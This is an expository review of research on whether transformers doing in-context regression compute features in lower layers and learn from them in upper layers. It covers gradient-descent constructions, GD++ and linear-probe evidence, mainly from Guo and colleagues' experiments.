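# Testing whether in-context learners divide the work between layers: probing, freezing, transplanting and ablation

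## The claim that lower layers prepare features and upper layers learn from them

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to take on a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. A language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will often produce the fourth translation, although nobody trained it on that list. The behaviour drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and researchers have since reproduced it in much smaller networks that take only numbers as input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, compares the examples to temporary training data that change the network's internal activations but not its weights.

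In one account of in-context learning, the lower layers turn each example into useful features, and the upper layers then fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, to those features. The account is attractive partly because statisticians have long worked this way, finding good features and then running a regression. If it is right, one could study the learning step separately from the features, and perhaps move it from one network to another. The best-developed test case is in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), in which Guo, Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on a regression task where the right features are known in advance.

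### What a transformer layer does

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and short lists of numbers in a regression task. The network holds one vector at each token's position, and every layer updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position computes weights over the positions in the sequence and takes in a weighted average of the information they hold. In the feed-forward step, a small network with one hidden layer transforms each position's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens. The transformers in question are decoders, so a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions.

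Each step adds its result to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes it as the representation of a token as it evolves over the layers, with every attention and feed-forward block writing into it.

Every layer contains both kinds of step, so the architecture doesn't determine whether the network computes nonlinear features first and compares examples second. Layers add to the stream, so later layers can still use the raw input unless some layer cancels it. A network whose upper layers work only from prepared features would be a special case, which training may or may not produce.

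### Regression from examples in the input

The sequence 1, 3, 2, 12, 3 contains two worked examples, input 1 with label 3 and input 2 with label 12, followed by input 3, whose label is missing. If every label in a sequence is the same multiple of its input's square, the multiple here is 3 and the missing label is 27. In the sequence 1, −1, 2, −4, 3, the multiple is −1 and the missing label is −9.

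All sequences share the squaring, so training can build it into the weights, but the multiple changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can get it only from the examples in that sequence. Both parts are necessary. A network that fitted a straight line through the origin to the raw inputs of the first sequence would find a slope of 5.4 and predict 16.2 instead of 27.

Guo and colleagues' task has the same shape with more dimensions. Each input x is a vector of 20 independent standard normal numbers. In place of squaring there is a feature map, Φ*, which is a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) with L layers and D outputs. Its weight matrices are random orthogonal matrices, which the experimenters draw once and then hold fixed for the whole experiment. Its nonlinearity is the leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, and a final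 step rescales the output to length one. For every sequence they then draw a fresh vector w of D weights, each from a normal distribution with variance τ² = 1, and compute the labels as

y = w·Φ*(x) + σz,

where z is standard normal noise. They varied L from 1 to 4, tried 5, 20 and 80 for D, and set the noise level σ to 0, 0.1 or 0.5. Their base setting is L = 2, D = 20 and σ = 0.1.

A sequence contains 41 examples, each made up of a token for x followed by a token for its label y. The network has to predict each label at the x-token just before it. A decoder can't use information from later positions, so the label isn't available when the network predicts it. One pass through the network therefore solves 41 regression problems, the first with no earlier examples and the last with 40. Fitting a linear regression requires products of features and labels, but at the start no token contains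 both. Some layer has to bring them together, which is a third job between computing the features and learning from them.

### The best possible predictor

Guo and colleagues chose this task because the ideal answer is known. The labels depend on x only through Φ*(x), so a predictor that knows Φ* loses nothing by replacing each input with its features. What remains is a linear model with normally distributed weights and normally distributed noise, and for that model the prediction with the smallest expected squared error comes from ridge regression. To predict the i-th label, one finds the weights ŵ that minimise

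Σ (w·Φ*(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ‖w‖², summed over the earlier examples j = 1, …, i − 1, with λ = σ²/τ²,

and multiplies: ŷ = ŵ·Φ*(xᵢ). This is the ridge prediction.

The value of λ comes from the negative log-probability of w. The noise contributes the summed squared errors divided by 2σ², and the prior on w contributes ‖w‖²/2τ². Multiplying the total by 2σ² gives the expression above. The distribution of w given the examples is normal, so its most probable value is also its mean, which minimises squared error.

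In the small example, suppose the labels carry noise of variance 1 and the multiple has prior variance 1, so that λ = 1. The features are 1 and 4. The estimated multiple is (1·3 + 4·12)/(1² + 4² + 1) = 51/18, or about 2.83, and the prediction for the input 3 is 25.5. This is below 27 because the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero, which is sensible with only two noisy examples.

The formula that Guo and colleagues print is slightly different, which matters to anyone reproducing the work. They divide the sum of squared errors by 2(i − 1), which makes it an average, put a factor λ/2 in front of the penalty, and state that λ = σ²/τ² is optimal. Multiplying their expression by 2(i − 1) gives an effective penalty of (i − 1)λ, which is too strong by a factor equal to the number of examples. With an averaged loss, the optimal value would be σ²/((i − 1)τ²). In the small example, the printed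 version gives 51/19 and a prediction of about 24.2. In the base setting with 40 earlier examples, it would apply a penalty of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.01. The features have length one, so the squared features from 40 examples sum to an average of 40/20 = 2 per direction, and along such a direction the estimate would shrink by about 17% instead of 0.5%. The error is probably only in the printed formula. If the plotted "optimal" curve had used such a heavy penalty, the trained transformers should have visibly beaten it, but the paper reports that they match it.

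It is tempting to say that an optimal network must therefore compute Φ* and then run a ridge regression. That is true of the function it computes, up to a small error. It is not quite true of the steps. The same prediction has a second form,

ŷ = k·(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where y is the list of earlier labels, K is the table of inner products Φ*(xⱼ)·Φ*(xₗ) between earlier examples, k is the list of inner products between the new example and the earlier ones, and I is the identity matrix. For the small example this also gives 25.5. Here the weights ŵ never appear, and the features enter only through their inner products, so any rotation of the feature space would do equally well. It is hard to see how a network of modest size could get these inner products without computing something close to Φ* along the way. But "something close to Φ*, somewhere along the way" is much weaker than "Φ* in the lower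 layers and the regression in the upper ones".

### The trained network and its error

The network is a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of width 256. Guo and colleagues trained it for 300,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 64 sequences, to minimise the squared error averaged over all 41 predictions. It saw about 19 million sequences, each with its own w, so memorising particular weight vectors would not help on a new sequence. They trained a separate transformer for each choice of L, D and σ, and each model had its own fixed Φ*.

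A network that always answered zero would have an expected squared error of 1 + σ², or 1.01 in the base setting, because the features have length one and the weights have variance one. No predictor can have an expected squared error below the noise variance, 0.01. The ridge predictor's error starts at 1.01 with no examples and falls towards 0.01 as examples accumulate. Guo and colleagues found that the trained transformers consistently matched the ridge predictor's error in the settings they tried. The noise level and the number of features changed the attainable error more than the depth of Φ* did.

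In the conference version of the paper, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) added feature maps of 8, 12 and 16 layers, and also replaced the perceptron with simple functions of each coordinate, such as squares and exponentials. The transformers still matched the optimum in these tests, but with wide feature maps of 100, 200 or 300 outputs, their error was slightly above it. "Near-optimal" is therefore a fair description of the main experiments, but it applies to the particular task sizes tested.

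### Why a low error leaves the question open

A near-optimal error rules out that the network is running a linear regression on the raw inputs or ignoring the examples. The network must do something equivalent to applying Φ* and fitting weights. But the error depends only on the outputs, so two networks can have the same error even if they divide this work differently between their layers.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x, can produce the same outputs from different hidden layers. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, but can change the hidden layer completely. The paper illustrates this with a solution whose hidden representations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant. It also shows that neither low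 generalisation error nor robustness to input noise forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, whereas robustness to weight noise does. The proofs cover linear networks, and simulations suggest that the principle carries over to nonlinear ones, but the results don't establish what a given transformer does.

Ordinary training also produces such differences. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with the activity produced by a different string, and looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement switched the answer in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These counts measure how many units carry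 a variable, not how layers divide the work, but neither property could be inferred from the accuracy figures.

The closest evidence on in-context learning itself comes from Gibson and colleagues, who trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state of a random process from the states so far. The networks that generalised to new processes used attention to find earlier occurrences of the current state and report what had followed them. In a minimal model, they showed that a second mechanism can also generalise optimally, at least with suitable architectures. It averages an encoding of all neighbouring pairs of states into one summary vector, then decodes the prediction from that vector. This mechanism compresses the whole context beforehand instead of looking things up at the moment of prediction. When both mechanisms predict optimally, comparing their errors cannot distinguish them.

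Preparation and learning can also alternate in regression. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied a linear task, without a feature map, where the hidden weights come from a branching tree of possibilities. In their trained transformers, an early layer estimates part of the weight vector from the examples, and a feed-forward block uses that estimate to select which information the next attention step should pool. The model therefore starts learning from the examples before it has finished extracting information from them. Their theory does not show that depth helps in this way when the weights are normally distributed, as Guo and colleagues' are, so preparation and learning may not alternate there. Still, Raj and Reddy's result shows that even for regression, whether features come first and learning afterwards is an empirical question.

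In an interleaved network for Guo and colleagues' task, the early layers could compute a rough version of Φ*, the middle layers could fit weights to that version, and the later layers could improve the features and the fit together. If its final prediction were as close to the ridge prediction as that of a network with a clean break after the fourth layer, the two networks would have the same error curve.

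### Four claims under one name

Guo and colleagues prove that some transformer can prepare features in its lower layers and learn from them in its upper layers, and they offer two kinds of evidence that trained transformers do something similar. Linear regressions fitted to the activations recover the feature values best at fairly low layers, and upper layers taken from a trained network can solve a plain linear task when a new input layer is trained to feed them. These results support different versions of the claim that layers divide the work, and there are at least four versions to distinguish.

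The *order claim* is that feature values become readable at earlier layers than regression predictions do. "Readable" means that an outside observer can recover them from the activations with a simple fitted formula. The claim is only about what information is present at each layer, so it could hold even if the network doesn't use the features to make its predictions. For example, the fourth layer might write Φ*(x) into a part of the residual stream that no later layer uses, while the prediction arrives by another route.

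That network fails the *use claim*, which is that the prediction causally depends on the feature values that can be read from the activations. Changing those values, with everything else held fixed, should change the prediction in the same way it would change the output of a regression on those features. The use claim can hold even if the upper layers also rely on other information. They could run their regression on the features and also use the raw x, still present in the residual stream, to correct errors left by the lower layers.

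The *interface claim* excludes this. Under this claim, the upper layers need only the feature-label pairs at a particular split layer, where the experimenter divides the network, and some bookkeeping, such as which token is which. One could then discard everything else in the activations at that layer without loss. The upper layers might still be specialized for the outputs of Φ*. Their weights could encode the typical correlations among those outputs, which would speed up regression on those features but worsen it on features with other correlations.

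Such specialists do not satisfy the *reuse claim*, which is that the upper layers carry out the same learning step when their features come from another source. People usually mean this version when they speak of a general learning module in the upper layers.

A network can satisfy one of the four claims without satisfying all those before it. Its upper layers might regress well on any features supplied to them but also use the raw inputs in normal operation, in which case the reuse claim would hold and the interface claim would fail. A successful transplant therefore cannot replace a test of what the upper layers take from the lower ones in the network where they were trained. Similarly, the interleaved network above might depend on its features at every stage but begin forming a prediction before they are complete. That would satisfy the use claim but leave the order claim doubtful.

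## Theory: transformers that could work this way, and transformers that need not

Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer's upper layers can learn from features computed in its lower layers, and they do so by specifying the weights of such a transformer. Their Theorem 1 covers every feature map Φ* that is an L-layer perceptron with leaky ReLUs. The first L + 2 layers of the transformer compute Φ*(x) at each x-token and copy it onto the label token that follows. Each remaining layer except the last takes one step of gradient descent on the ridge regression problem, and the last layer turns the result into a prediction. At every position, this prediction differs from the ridge prediction by at most ε, which can be chosen in advance.

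### From inputs to feature-label pairs

The construction computes Φ* one layer at a time. For a layer with weight matrix B, the feed-forward step computes Bx and −Bx and passes both through ordinary ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.01 times the second result from the first gives the leaky ReLU. In the attention step that follows, each x-token attends only to itself and replaces its old input with the new result. After L rounds, the x-tokens hold Φ*(x) and no longer hold the raw x.

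The copy takes one more attention step. Position k gives position ℓ the score k(1 − (k − ℓ − 1)²), and a ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The score is positive only for ℓ = k − 1, so each token receives content only from the token just before it. The weights also block content from label tokens, so the only transfer is of features from each input to its own label.

An x-token now holds Φ*(x), a label token holds Φ*(x) and y, and the rest of the activations encode only position. The interface claim is therefore true of this network by design. The reuse claim is also true, because the regression layers work for any features whose length is below a fixed bound.

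The copy is there because of the form of the gradient. Write φⱼ for Φ*(xⱼ) and w for the current weights. For the averaged loss that Guo and colleagues use, a gradient step for the i-th prediction is

w ← w − η [ (1/(i − 1)) Σ (w·φⱼ − yⱼ)φⱼ + λw ],

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the earlier examples. It contains the products yⱼφⱼ. An attention head outputs a sum over tokens, and each term is a score times a value, both computed from one earlier token and the current one. If the features sit in one token and the label in the next, each term can contain one or the other, but the sum has no term with their product. Guo and colleagues give this argument for attention with ReLU scores and call it heuristic, so it doesn't prove that a single layer of ordinary attention must fail.

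*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence that trained networks use a layer to pair inputs with labels. Its networks had two attention layers and no feed-forward steps, and were trained on sequences that alternate between inputs and labels. They reached the error of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the error fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. The first layer probably pairs inputs with labels, which leaves only the second for learning.

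### One gradient step as one attention layer

In the sequence 1, 3, 2, 12, 3 from the squaring task, the two examples have features 1 and 4 and labels 3 and 12. With λ = 0, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the residuals w·φⱼ − yⱼ are −3 and −12, so the average gradient is −(3·1 + 12·4)/2 = −25.5 and the first step raises the weight to 2.55. The residuals are then −0.45 and −1.8, and the second step raises the weight to about 2.93. The input 3 has feature 9, so the predictions after the two steps are 22.95 and about 26.4, approaching 27.

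Each term of that gradient has the form of an attention term. The current token supplies w, the earlier token supplies φⱼ and yⱼ, the score is the residual, and the value is −ηφⱼ. Attention adds its output to the residual stream, so if the x-token stores w in some of its entries, the layer updates w in place.

The actual construction uses three heads. After the copy, both the x-token and the label token contain φⱼ, so each contributes half of w·φⱼ, and only the label token contributes −yⱼ. A ReLU cannot produce negative scores, so one head adds a large constant to the residual and a second subtracts the constant. The third head shrinks w to account for the penalty. One layer does this at all x-tokens in parallel, and each x-token keeps its own w, fitted to the examples before it. The final layer multiplies w by the features of the current input.

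Von Oswald and colleagues had found a simpler arrangement for linear attention, which uses the scores directly instead of converting them into positive weights that sum to one. Each layer replaces every label yⱼ with its residual, the part the current fit leaves unexplained, so no token needs to store w. In the example, the labels 3 and 12 become 0.45 and 1.8, and the empty label entry of the new input becomes −22.95, which is the prediction with its sign reversed. The next layer uses these values as its labels and takes another step. This works when every example can attend to every other one. In a decoder it is no longer exact, because only the examples before a label can contribute to its update. Storing a separate w at each x-token avoids the problem.

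What a linear probe can recover depends on whether the network updates w or the labels. In Guo and colleagues' construction, the x-token holds w and the features side by side, but their product appears only in the last layer. A linear probe cannot multiply two parts of an activation, so it would recover almost nothing of the prediction before then. If the network updates labels instead, the prediction builds up in a single entry, layer by layer. A smooth improvement in the probe's predictions across layers would therefore be consistent with computing features first and running gradient descent afterwards, but not with the specific construction in the proof of Theorem 1.

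### How deep and wide the construction has to be

The number of gradient steps in Theorem 1 is roughly

3κ log(B·B_w/2ε), with κ = 1 + B²/λ,

where B is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors and B_w/2 is one on the length of the ridge weights. κ is a worst-case ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the steepest direction, and then makes slow progress along the flattest. A smaller ε costs few extra layers because it enters through a logarithm, but the depth grows in proportion to κ.

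Guo and colleagues do not work this out for their own experiments. In their base setting, the features have length one and λ = 0.01, so κ = 101. The vector of 20 weights typically has a length of about 4.5. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,150 gradient steps, whereas the trained network has 12 layers in all.

The bound is pessimistic, but the gap remains in a more typical case. With L = 2, preparation takes four layers and the final product takes one, which leaves seven gradient steps. The average curvature per direction is 1/20, since the features have length one in 20 dimensions. With the proof's step size, seven steps would cover only about a third of the distance to the ridge solution in a direction of average curvature. The trained network matches the ridge predictor's error, so it must use something faster than these steps as written.

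The construction needs vectors of width 70 and 5 heads, and the trained network exceeds both, with width 256 and 8 heads. The construction differs from the experiments in smaller ways. It uses ReLU scores where a GPT-2-style network uses softmax, and it omits the experiments' rescaling of Φ* to length one. It also applies the same λ to the averaged loss at every position, although the ideal λ for that loss falls as examples accumulate. A different score in the third head would correct this, but it would also raise κ to about 4,000 at the fortieth example.

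Theorem 2 extends the construction to sequences without separate labels. Each vector depends on the k vectors before it,

xᵢ₊₁ = WᵀΦ*(xᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xᵢ) + noise,

with a new matrix W for each sequence and the same Φ* throughout. Copying now happens twice. The first copy brings the preceding k − 1 vectors to the current token, because Φ* needs all k of them as its input. Once the features are complete, the second copy brings the previous token's features to the current one. The vector xᵢ is the target that those earlier features should have predicted, so the second copy creates the feature-target pair that regression requires.

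Here the construction is too large to fit in the trained network. In the main experiment of this kind, k is 3, the vectors have 20 entries and Φ* has 80 outputs, so W has 1,600 entries. The construction stores an estimate of all of them at each token, which takes a width of 1,905 and 60 heads. The trained network has a width of 256 and 8 heads but still comes close to the optimal error, so it must represent its fit more compactly.

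The two theorems show that weights exist with which a transformer divides the work in this way. Experimenters can use these results to decide what to look for and at which tokens. The theorems don't show whether training produces such weights. Guo and colleagues also bound the number of training sequences that suffice for an error close to that of the constructed network, but that bound doesn't constrain the weights.

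### When training does produce gradient descent

In the simplest case, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free linear regression, with ten examples in ten dimensions and each input already in the same token as its label. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. A network that used the average of the two sets of weights also had the same error, which is much stronger evidence of a match than agreement between outputs.

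In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a learned network that runs its own optimisation procedure when it processes an input. Their network is one layer of linear attention, trained to predict the next vector in sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. The matrix W is diagonal, with entries of absolute value one, and changes from sequence to sequence. If training starts from a suitable point and the distribution of the first vector meets a certain condition, training converges to weights that take exactly one gradient step on the least-squares problem posed by the sequence. The condition holds, for example, if the first vector's coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

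One step is often not enough. With normally distributed first vectors and long sequences, the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. The network uses the same step size for all sequences, although the curvature of the problem depends on the size of the first vector. If a coordinate starts at v and has variance σ², the ratio of its predicted to correct value tends to v²/(5σ²), so the prediction is a small fraction of the correct value when the coordinate starts close to zero. One step is exact when the first vector has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size.

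Zheng and colleagues then fixed the first vector at all ones, which violates the condition, and proved that training no longer ends at a plain gradient step. They write in the abstract that this happens "generally", but they proved it only for this case. In their simulations, the resulting weights resembled gradient descent with a correction for curvature. When they held the off-diagonal entries of two weight matrices constant during training, the plain step returned.

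So whether training arrives at gradient descent depends on the data, even in a one-layer network with nothing else to learn. Zheng and colleagues also paired the vectors by hand, putting the current vector and the previous one in each token. No paper discussed here gives a comparable proof for a deep network that must find the features, pair them with labels and learn from them.

### Layers that reshape the inputs while they learn

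With more layers, trained networks outperform plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear attention networks with K layers generally had a lower error than K plain steps, and they could reproduce the difference with a variant that they call GD++. Each layer still updates the fit, but it also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ,

where the columns of X are the inputs in the sequence and γ is a small number. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose XXᵀ has the values 4 and 1 along two directions, and γ = 0.1. The layer multiplies the first component of every input by 0.6 and the second by 0.9, and the two values become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so the next gradient step can be larger and makes more even progress.

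For a network with five separate layers, GD++ needed a step size and a γ for each layer to almost perfectly match the trained network's outputs and how they change with the test input. Averaging the weights of the trained and hand-built networks had worked for one layer but raised the error for five, so the evidence about the inner steps is weaker. The evidence is stronger for a two-layer version that applies the same weights twice, where averaging still worked.

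Multiplying the gradient by a matrix, called preconditioning, gives the same speed-up without changing the inputs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this for linear regression in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. The best possible single layer of linear attention takes one preconditioned step. Its matrix is part of the trained weights and so is the same for every sequence, whereas GD++ adapts to the inputs of each sequence.

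Either version would help to explain how 12 layers can match many more steps of plain gradient descent. Both also complicate the idea of a general learning module. A fixed preconditioner suits features with the correlations seen in training but may work badly for others. With GD++, the features keep changing after learning has begun, and because each sequence has its own XXᵀ, no fixed linear formula can undo the change for all sequences. The original features would therefore be harder to recover with a probe in later layers, even though the network is still using them.

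### Features built between learning steps

GD++ describes networks whose inputs are already the right features, and it cannot produce Φ* by itself. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves that linear attention of any depth cannot beat the best linear predictor on a nonlinear function of normally distributed inputs. The nonlinear features therefore have to come from the feed-forward steps, or from softmax, which the proof does not cover. The question is whether the network computes all of these features before the in-context learning starts.

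Von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer with one feed-forward block followed by one linear attention layer on sine-wave regression. It behaved almost exactly like a perceptron whose last layer receives one gradient step. The work was cleanly divided, with the feed-forward block computing features and the attention layer learning from them, but a network with only one attention layer has to divide it this way.

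Sun and colleagues describe the alternative for deeper networks, using labels that are quadratic functions of d variables, with new random coefficients in each sequence. Such a function has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 terms, or 231 for 20 variables. If a feed-forward block computes all of them, one attention layer can take a gradient step on all the coefficients. If the vectors are too narrow to hold all the terms, a single block is not enough, and each missing term adds at least one to the expected squared error.

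A deep network can avoid this by computing the products one group at a time. One block computes the products of all the variables with the first variable, then takes a gradient step on the weights of those products and of the constant and linear terms. The next block replaces these products with those involving the second variable and updates their weights. Later blocks do the same for each remaining variable, and then the cycle repeats. This is block-coordinate descent, and for d variables a width of 2d + 1 is enough, which is 41 for 20 variables. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to higher-degree polynomials, where later blocks build on the products from earlier ones.

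On the squaring task, such a network starts predicting before it has computed x². Its first block has only the raw x, so it fits a slope of 5.4 and predicts 16.2. The second block computes x² and fits it to the error that remains. This raises the prediction only to about 17.5, because the slope already accounts for most of the labels. Further rounds shift the weight from x to x², and the prediction approaches the correct answer, 27.

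These theorems, like Guo and colleagues', establish only that suitable weights exist. In the accompanying experiments, networks with vectors of width 12 learned quadratic functions with 15 terms, and did better with more layers. Fifteen features don't fit into twelve entries, so these networks probably used some features before computing others. In a second experiment, on cubic functions, Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of 10-layer network. Error was much higher when the feed-forward blocks could use only the original inputs than when they could use features from earlier blocks. Later blocks therefore build on earlier features, although this doesn't show when the networks update the fit.

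Interleaving is useful here when a network lacks space, but Guo and colleagues' base network has ample space, with 20 features and a width of 256. It is short of layers, however, and starting the regression on half-finished features would give it more learning steps, so an interleaved solution remains possible. Sun and colleagues leave open whether training prefers any particular allocation of features to layers.

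### What each account predicts

Freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones on the same task is a weak way to separate these accounts. The original upper weights remain a solution, so retraining can succeed whatever the lower layers do. The test becomes informative if the new upper layers lack something that one of the accounts requires, such as feed-forward blocks.

In the table below, the split layer comes just after the point where, according to the first two accounts, the network has computed Φ* and paired it with the labels. The GD++ row assumes that the network computes Φ* first and then reshapes it during the regression. The predictions about feed-forward blocks hold strictly only for attention without softmax, because softmax attention can itself produce some nonlinear features.

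| Account | Linear probe | Freeze the lower layers, train new upper layers | Transplant the upper layers | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features first, then plain gradient descent, as in the construction of Guo and colleagues | Features become readable before the prediction does, and remain readable to the end. | New upper layers without feed-forward blocks can regain the original error. | The upper layers regress well on any features within the same length bound. | Apart from the copy, blocking attention between tokens in the lower layers does no harm. Neither does removing feed-forward blocks from the upper layers. |
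| Features first, then layers that reshape them and update the fit, as in the GD++ of von Oswald and colleagues | Features become readable first, then harder to read while the prediction improves. | New upper layers without feed-forward blocks can regain the original error. | The upper layers regress well if the new features have a similar scale and similar correlations, or if the connector gives them these. | Cancelling the changes to the features in the upper layers, but keeping the updates to the fit, raises the error. |
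| Features built between gradient steps, as in the construction of Sun and colleagues | The prediction starts to improve while some features are still missing. | New upper layers without feed-forward blocks fall short, because some features are still missing. | The upper layers fall short on a plain linear task if they update only some of the weights. | Blocking attention between tokens in the lower layers raises the error, even if the copy stays intact. So does removing feed-forward blocks from the upper layers. |

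## Linear probes for feature values and regression predictions

A linear probe is a linear regression that an experimenter fits to predict a chosen quantity from the activations of one layer in a trained network, without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on new sequences, the activations contain the quantity, and a weighted sum can extract it. Guo and colleagues used probes to find which layers of their trained transformers hold the feature values Φ*(x) and the ridge prediction.

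### How the probes work

Guo and colleagues ran each trained network on 2,560 new sequences and stored the activations after each of the 12 layers. They kept 256 sequences for testing and fitted the probes to the other 2,304 by ordinary least squares, with no penalty term. Each layer had its own probes, one set for x-tokens and another for label tokens, but the same probe served all 41 positions of a token type. Each fit therefore used 94,464 activation vectors to estimate 256 coefficients per predicted number, so there was little risk of overfitting.

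This gives three curves of probe error across the layers. Two are for Φ*(xᵢ), one at the x-token and one at the label token that follows it. The third is for the ridge prediction of yᵢ at the x-token, where the network has to make its own prediction. Guo and colleagues ran the procedure three times and averaged the results. The repeats measure variation in the probe's data, not how much the curves would differ between training runs.

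They divide each error by the mean square of the target:

normalised error = E‖Ah − g‖² / E‖g‖²,

where h is the activation vector, A holds the probe's coefficients and g is the target. A value of 0 means that the probe recovers the target exactly, and a value of 1 means that it does no better than always predicting zero. In the base setting, the 20 features have a typical size of 0.22 each, and a normalised error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of 0.07.

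A feature curve starts below 1, however, because the raw input already predicts part of each feature. Before the rescaling to length one, each output of a one-layer feature map is the leaky ReLU of a standard normal number z, which equals 0.505z + 0.495|z|. The first term is linear in x and accounts for 51% of the feature's mean square. The mean of the second term is a constant and accounts for another 31%. The remaining 18% depends on x nonlinearly. A linear regression on the raw input would therefore have a normalised error of 0.49, or 0.18 with a constant term.

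Guo and colleagues plot the result for the raw input as "layer 0", which is a better baseline for the later layers than a value of 1. Their printed formula has no constant term, but hidden layers can supply one, so part of an early drop in the curve may come from that constant rather than from nonlinear features. They also use the raw input as layer 0 for the label tokens, although a label token holds only y at that stage.

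For the ridge prediction, only the part of the curve between layer 0 and the last layer is new evidence, because both ends follow from the set-up. Reversing the signs of w and the noise reverses the sign of the prediction but leaves x unchanged, so no linear function of x can predict it, and the error at layer 0 is 1. At the last layer, the network uses a linear readout to produce an output that closely matches the ridge prediction, so a linear probe must also succeed.

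### Features become readable before predictions

In Guo and colleagues' results, the probe's error for the feature values at x-tokens falls through the lower layers and rises through the upper ones, while its error for the ridge prediction falls throughout. The transformer needs more layers to compute deeper feature maps. For maps of one, two, three and four layers, the probe recovers the features most accurately after transformer layers 1, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. At label tokens, the features appear later, at layers 5 to 6, and the probe recovers them less accurately.

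The separation is clearest in the run with a four-layer feature map and noise of 0.1. The features are in place at the x-tokens after layer 5 and at the label tokens after layer 6, and the prediction starts to improve at layer 7. The construction in Theorem 1 would also need six layers to compute and copy these features. But Guo and colleagues describe the separation as strong only "in certain runs". In the base setting, with a two-layer feature map, the construction would finish copying after layer 4. The trained network's features are most readable at the x-tokens after layer 3 but don't appear at the label tokens until layer 5 or 6, and the curves don't show what the network does in between.

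In the upper layers, the features fade and the prediction improves gradually, whereas the construction would keep the features and produce the prediction only in the last layer. A network that reshapes its features as it learns, as in GD++, would show both the fading and the gradual improvement. A simpler possible explanation for the fading is that training gives the network no reason to preserve the features once no later step needs them.

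Guo and colleagues call the copying to the label tokens "lossy" because the probe error is higher there. The network might lose information at this step, or it might store it in another form. The regression needs the products yΦ*(x), summed over examples. If a label token held only its example's product, a linear probe for Φ*(x) would fail because y is negative as often as positive, but the token would still hold what the regression needs from that example.

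Fitting one probe to all positions creates a similar ambiguity. For a three-layer feature map, Guo and colleagues split the probe's errors between the first four of the 41 positions and the other 37. The lower layers computed the features about equally well in both groups, but the upper layers appeared to retain them less well at the early positions. The later positions largely determined the probe's coefficients, so the early positions may have lost the features, or they may only hold them in a different arrangement.

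### Copying in sequences without separate labels

Guo and colleagues also looked for the two copying steps in Theorem 2, which copy first the recent vectors and then the previous token's features. They probed a network trained on sequences where each vector depends on the three before it through a two-layer feature map with 80 outputs, with noise of 0.5.

An attention step can copy a vector and multiply it by a matrix at the same time. The probes for the first copy therefore targeted each earlier vector after multiplication by its part of Φ*'s first weight matrix. The product for the previous vector appeared at layer 3, and the product for the vector before that appeared at layer 4. Layer 4 also seemed to complete the features except for rescaling them to length one. The error for the rescaled features kept falling until layer 6.

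For the second copy, the probes recovered the previous token's features at the current token, but not the features from two or more tokens back. This contrast is useful because the same kind of probe, on the same activations, recovers only the features that the regression needs, but part of the contrast would arise without a second copy. After the first copy, the current token holds two of the three vectors that Φ* uses to compute the previous token's features, but only one of the three it uses for the features two tokens back. A linear probe could therefore partly predict the previous token's features from the copied inputs alone.

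The order of the steps was also less clear in another run with 20 features instead of 80, where the earlier vectors and the intermediate steps of Φ* were all most readable after layer 4. Probing only at the end of each layer can't show the order of steps that finish in the same layer.

### Choosing between several feature maps

Guo and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of three or six feature maps, each with three layers. Each sequence uses one of the maps, and the network must infer which one from the examples. The best predictor computes a ridge prediction with each map and averages these predictions, giving more weight to the maps that have explained the labels well so far. The printed formula for the weights appears to be missing a minus sign, because it gives the most weight to the maps with the largest past errors.

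With three maps and noise of 0.1, the features of all three were most readable at layer 3, one layer earlier than in the network with a single three-layer map. The three ridge predictions became more readable from layer 4, and the weights became readable abruptly at layer 10. By the last layer, mainly the prediction for the correct map was still readable, and the features of the other two maps were no more readable than from the raw input.

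With noise of 0.5, the weights followed a similar curve. However, the features of the three maps stayed about equally readable in the upper layers, and the last layer still held all three predictions. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the network drops unlikely maps during the regression when noise is low, and finishes all the regressions before selecting when noise is high, but they say this needs further experiments.

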